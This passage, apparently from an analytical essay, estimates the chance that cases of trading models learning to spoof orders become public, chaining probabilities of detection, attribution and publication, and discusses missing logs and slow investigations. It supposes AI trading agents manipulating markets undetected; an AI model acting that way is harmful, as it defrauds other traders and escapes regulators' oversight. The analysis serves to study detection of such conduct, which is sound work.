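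A case becomes public only if somebody notices the orders, an investigator establishes that a model learned the behaviour, and an authority or firm publishes that finding. If the chances of these steps were 50, 30 and 30 per cent, 4.5 per cent of cases would become public. With more optimistic chances of 80, 60 and 50 per cent, 24 per cent would. For 80 per cent of cases to become public, each step would need to succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

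A figure that high is hard to defend. The first step, noticing the spoofing, may sometimes be likely, because traders who lose money have a reason to complain, and several of Coscia's victims testified against him. The independent controls that the FMSB recommends, which look for suspicious patterns in an agent's orders, could help too. But to establish that a machine learned to spoof, the investigator would still need logs that the firm may not have kept, and the authority could often close the matter privately or as a failure of controls.

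For regulated exchanges, a q of between 5 and 25 per cent therefore seems more reasonable, though this is a judgement, as nobody has measured the rates behind it. It is probably lower for crypto exchanges where traders do not have to keep records or answer to a supervisor. It is also lower for recent trading, because investigations are slow. The French ruling against Virtu came more than six years after the trading it concerned, so a case about similar trading in 2025 might not become public until after 2031.

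The absence of publicly known cases of learned manipulation is stronger evidence against there having been many cases than against there having been one. If each case independently had a 5 per cent chance of becoming public, the probability that all of them stayed hidden would be 36 per cent for 20 cases and 0.6 per cent for 100. But the cases might all stay hidden for the same reason. If there were an even chance that no authority ever examined training records closely enough to recognise learned behaviour, the probability that no case became public would be at least 50 per cent, however many there had been.
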